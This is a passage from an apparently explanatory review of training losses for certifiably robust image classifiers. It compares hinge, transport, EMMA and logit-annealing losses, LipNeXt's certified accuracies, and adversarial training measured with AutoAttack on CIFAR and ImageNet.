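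The transport term alone is poor at classification because it maximizes an average, which can leave some points on the wrong side if others gain enough. Serrurier and colleagues show that it separates two interlocking half-moons badly, even though they are easy to separate. They therefore keep the hinge loss and give it a weight of 50 in their experiments.

Their largest experiment tested eyeglasses detection in 128×128-pixel photographs of faces. The table gives accuracy in percent under two attacks with Euclidean perturbations of length 2 and 5. The last three rows are for networks with a Lipschitz constraint.

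| Training | Unaltered | Projected gradient, 2 | Projected gradient, 5 | Carlini–Wagner, 2 | Carlini–Wagner, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 98.0 | 82.0 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 13.2 |
| Logistic loss | 94.5 | 84.2 | 48.0 | 79.0 | 32.8 |
| Hinge, m = 1 | 97.2 | 88.7 | 34.9 | 80.8 | 29.5 |
| Hinge and transport, m = 1 | 96.1 | 88.8 | 69.8 | 88.6 | 56.4 |

The three constrained networks share an architecture, so the differences between them come from the loss. Adding the transport term lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points and raised accuracy against perturbations of length 5 by 27 to 35 points. But the comparison puts the plain hinge loss at a disadvantage, because with m = 1 it did not reward moving an image farther than 1 from the boundary. A larger m might have narrowed the robustness gap.

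These gains were also measured with attacks. The Lipschitz estimate that Serrurier and colleagues used for convolutional layers is not a strict upper bound, so these networks' scores do not strictly certify a distance to the decision boundary.

### What the target distance trades away

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, study what happens as m changes. They first show that a Lipschitz constraint excludes no decision boundary, which answers the objection that it makes networks too weak. Dividing a network's score by its Lipschitz constant meets the constraint without moving the boundary. The constraint does change which boundaries give a low loss.

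For a linear classifier, raising the target m has the same effect as strengthening the weight penalty. Training with target m and ‖w‖ at most 1 gives the same boundary as training with target 1 and ‖w‖ at most 1/m. In the earlier example with 99 points at (10, 0) and one at (0, 1), targets of 0.995, 7.07 and 9.95 give the same boundaries as penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Raising the target again moves the boundary away from the 99 points and closer to the single point.

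The same trade-off appears in networks. If the classes are a distance δ apart, a target m of up to δ/2 is compatible with zero loss. Above that, training has to give up some points to gain distance at others. When m is so large that no point reaches it, the hinge loss rewards only the average score, as the transport term does. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some pairs of non-overlapping classes, the resulting classifier is barely better than chance. By contrast, a small constrained network with a well-chosen target or temperature reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

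Their most detailed figures are for cross-entropy with a temperature τ that multiplies the scores before the loss. Lowering τ acts like raising m. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Euclidean perturbations.

| τ | Unaltered | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under attack, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 | 2.0 | 38.8 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 | 23.1 | 45.7 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 | 29.3 | 40.4 |
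| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 29.7 | 35.1 |

The last two columns describe the same networks and the same perturbation size. At τ = 8, the certificate covers 2% of the images and 39% are still classified correctly after the attack, so the true robust accuracy could be anywhere in between. At τ = 0.25, the two numbers are 5 points apart. Changing the loss affects both how robust the network is and how much of its robustness the certificate captures.

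Another of their experiments isolates the margin term more cleanly. They replaced all CIFAR-100 labels with random ones and trained the same constrained network with two losses. Both fitted more than 99% of the training labels. With the hinge and transport terms and m = 36/255, 91% of the training images had a certified distance of 36/255, compared with 38% for cross-entropy at τ = 256. The margin term increased certified distances as intended, although cross-entropy at such a high temperature is about the weakest baseline available. At 72/255, twice the target, the share fell to 19% even with the hinge.

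The labels were random, so accuracy on new images was 1%. A network can have large, proven margins on its training set without having learned anything about the task. Researchers therefore measure certified accuracy on test images, counting only those that the network classifies correctly and whose certificates cover the stated distance.

### The best certified results

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the best deterministic certificates in the 2025 and 2026 papers. A deterministic certificate is a guarantee that holds with certainty. Randomized smoothing, a competing method, averages predictions over many noisy copies of an image, and its guarantees hold only with high probability. The table gives LipNeXt's accuracy in percent under Euclidean perturbations.

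| Data | Parameters | Perturbation | Unaltered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 36/255 | 92.7 | 81.7 |
| CIFAR-10, with synthetic images | 512 million | 108/255 | 92.7 | 55.8 |
| CIFAR-100, with synthetic images | 512 million | 36/255 | 63.6 | 55.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 36/255 | 57.0 | 41.2 |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The two ImageNet rows are different networks, each trained for its own perturbation size.

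Progress on ImageNet at a radius of 36/255 has been steady but slow. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) reported the first deterministic certificates on that data set, with a certified accuracy of 35.0% for its LiResNet network. Lai and colleagues reached 40.7% in 2025 using 2 million synthetic images, and LipNeXt exceeded that in 2026 without synthetic images.

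None of these networks uses the hinge loss. LiResNet and LipNeXt use the EMMA ("efficient margin maximization") loss. Before applying cross-entropy, EMMA adds to each wrong score the most that an attacker could raise it relative to the right score by changing the input by at most ε. It caps this amount at the value that would tie the two scores.

Suppose the right score leads a wrong one by 0.3, and their difference can change by at most 1.4 per unit of input. The certified distance is 0.3/1.4, or about 0.21. If ε is 0.1, EMMA adds 0.14 to the wrong score, leaving a lead of 0.16. If ε is 0.5, an attacker could gain up to 0.7, which exceeds the lead, so EMMA adds only 0.3, enough to make the scores tie. This resembles adversarial training but uses a proven bound instead of an attack. Handling all wrong classes at once matters when there are many. In the first 100 passes over a data set with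 200 classes, the closest wrong class changed from one pass to the next for more than 30% of the images, so a loss that penalized only the closest wrong class kept changing which class it penalized.

Lai and colleagues use a loss called logit annealing,

−T(1 − p)^β · ln p,

where p is the probability of the right class after training has subtracted a fixed offset from its score and divided all scores by T. The offset demands a margin, much like the target m. The factor (1 − p)^β shrinks the loss of images that already have a large one. Lai and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity and cannot widen the margin of every image at once, so it should stop spending capacity on images that are safe. The flat part of the hinge loss does the same thing more abruptly.

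Hinge-type losses are still used. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) trains its Lipschitz networks, including one for ImageNet, with losses such as the combination of hinge and transport terms. But the best certified results now come from losses related to cross-entropy that include a margin.

### Loss, data or size?

Lai and colleagues improved LiResNet on ImageNet one change at a time. Switching to the logit annealing loss raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 35.3% to 36.6%. Changing the architecture, including its orthogonal layers, then raised it to 37.6%. At 108/255, the new loss raised certified accuracy from 16.9% to 18.7%, and the architecture added 0.9 points. Clean accuracy rose slightly with every change, from 47.3% to 49.3%.

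On CIFAR-10, the new loss mostly raised robustness at some perturbation sizes and lowered it at others. In one network, robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points at a perturbation size of 36/255 and fell by 2 points at 108/255.

Both of these comparisons are between margin-based losses. Lai and colleagues also compared logit annealing with plain cross-entropy on CIFAR-100. The median certified distance was 0.258 with cross-entropy and 0.284 with logit annealing, about 10% higher. A version of cross-entropy that rewards larger margins without limit reached 0.275. Most of the distance therefore came from the constraint on the network, and the margin term added a modest amount.

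Training data and network size can contribute more. For a LipNeXt network with 256 million parameters, adding synthetic images raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 79.2% at distance 36/255, and from 43.3% to 54.9% at 108/255. *LipNeXt* also compares networks with the same depth and type of loss on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Making the layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at distance 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without synthetic images, a larger network raised certified accuracy at 36/255 but lowered it at 108/255. *LipNeXt* attributes the drop to overfitting.

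Accuracy on unaltered images falls slightly on CIFAR-10 and much more on ImageNet. LipNeXt correctly classifies 57% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 41% when trained for a distance of 1, compared with 78% for the ordinary network in the 2018 experiments of Elsayed and colleagues. Training also takes a lot of computation. One pass over ImageNet takes the largest LipNeXt 17.8 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for the 86-million-parameter network of Lai and colleagues. At prediction time, the certificate requires no extra passes through the network.

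### Adversarial training under strong attacks

Adversarial training gives no certificate, so its measured robustness depends on the quality of the attack used to test it. AutoAttack has become the usual test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four attacks it combines. Two are versions of projected gradient descent whose step sizes adjust automatically, one maximizing cross-entropy and the other a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores. The third searches for the nearest boundary point, and the fourth changes random squares of the image without using gradients. AutoAttack's fixed settings make results comparable between papers.

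*VanillaBench* (2026) tested adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack and compared them with ordinary ones. The ranges below are percentages for the networks it tested, not the best results on record.

| Data | Change per pixel value | Ordinary reference network, unaltered | Adversarially trained, unaltered | Adversarially trained, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.4 | 82–94 | 27–64 |
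| ImageNet | 4/255 | 93.6 | 50–84 | 26–64 |

The best of these results exceed the 47% that MMA training reached on CIFAR-10 in 2018, even though AutoAttack is the harder test. Clean accuracy is still at least 5 points below the reference on CIFAR-10 and about 10 points below it on ImageNet. The reference networks differ in architecture, but *VanillaBench* also found a substantial drop in clean accuracy between networks of the same architecture. Training also takes longer, because with seven attack steps each update requires about eight gradient computations instead of one.

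The training method accounts for most of the step from no robustness to some. In the squared-loss comparison, it raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained with cross-entropy from zero to about 42% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The spread from 27% to 64% is harder to attribute, because the networks differ in size, data and training recipe. Size probably plays a part. In the positions that *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists from RobustBench, a public ranking, the very large WideResNet-94-16 leads on CIFAR-10, though a much smaller WideResNet-28-10 is ninth. On ImageNet, extra data cannot explain much, since 29 of the 30 robust networks in *VanillaBench* used none.

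LipNeXt's certified 81.7% on CIFAR-10 is not directly comparable with the 64% under AutoAttack, because the two figures refer to very different attackers. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 numbers by 8/255 produces a perturbation of Euclidean length 1.74, about twelve times the certified 36/255. If all the numbers change at once, the certificate covers changes of only up to about 0.65/255 each, which is less than one brightness level. For ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels, the certificate at distance 1 gives nearly the same protection per pixel value.
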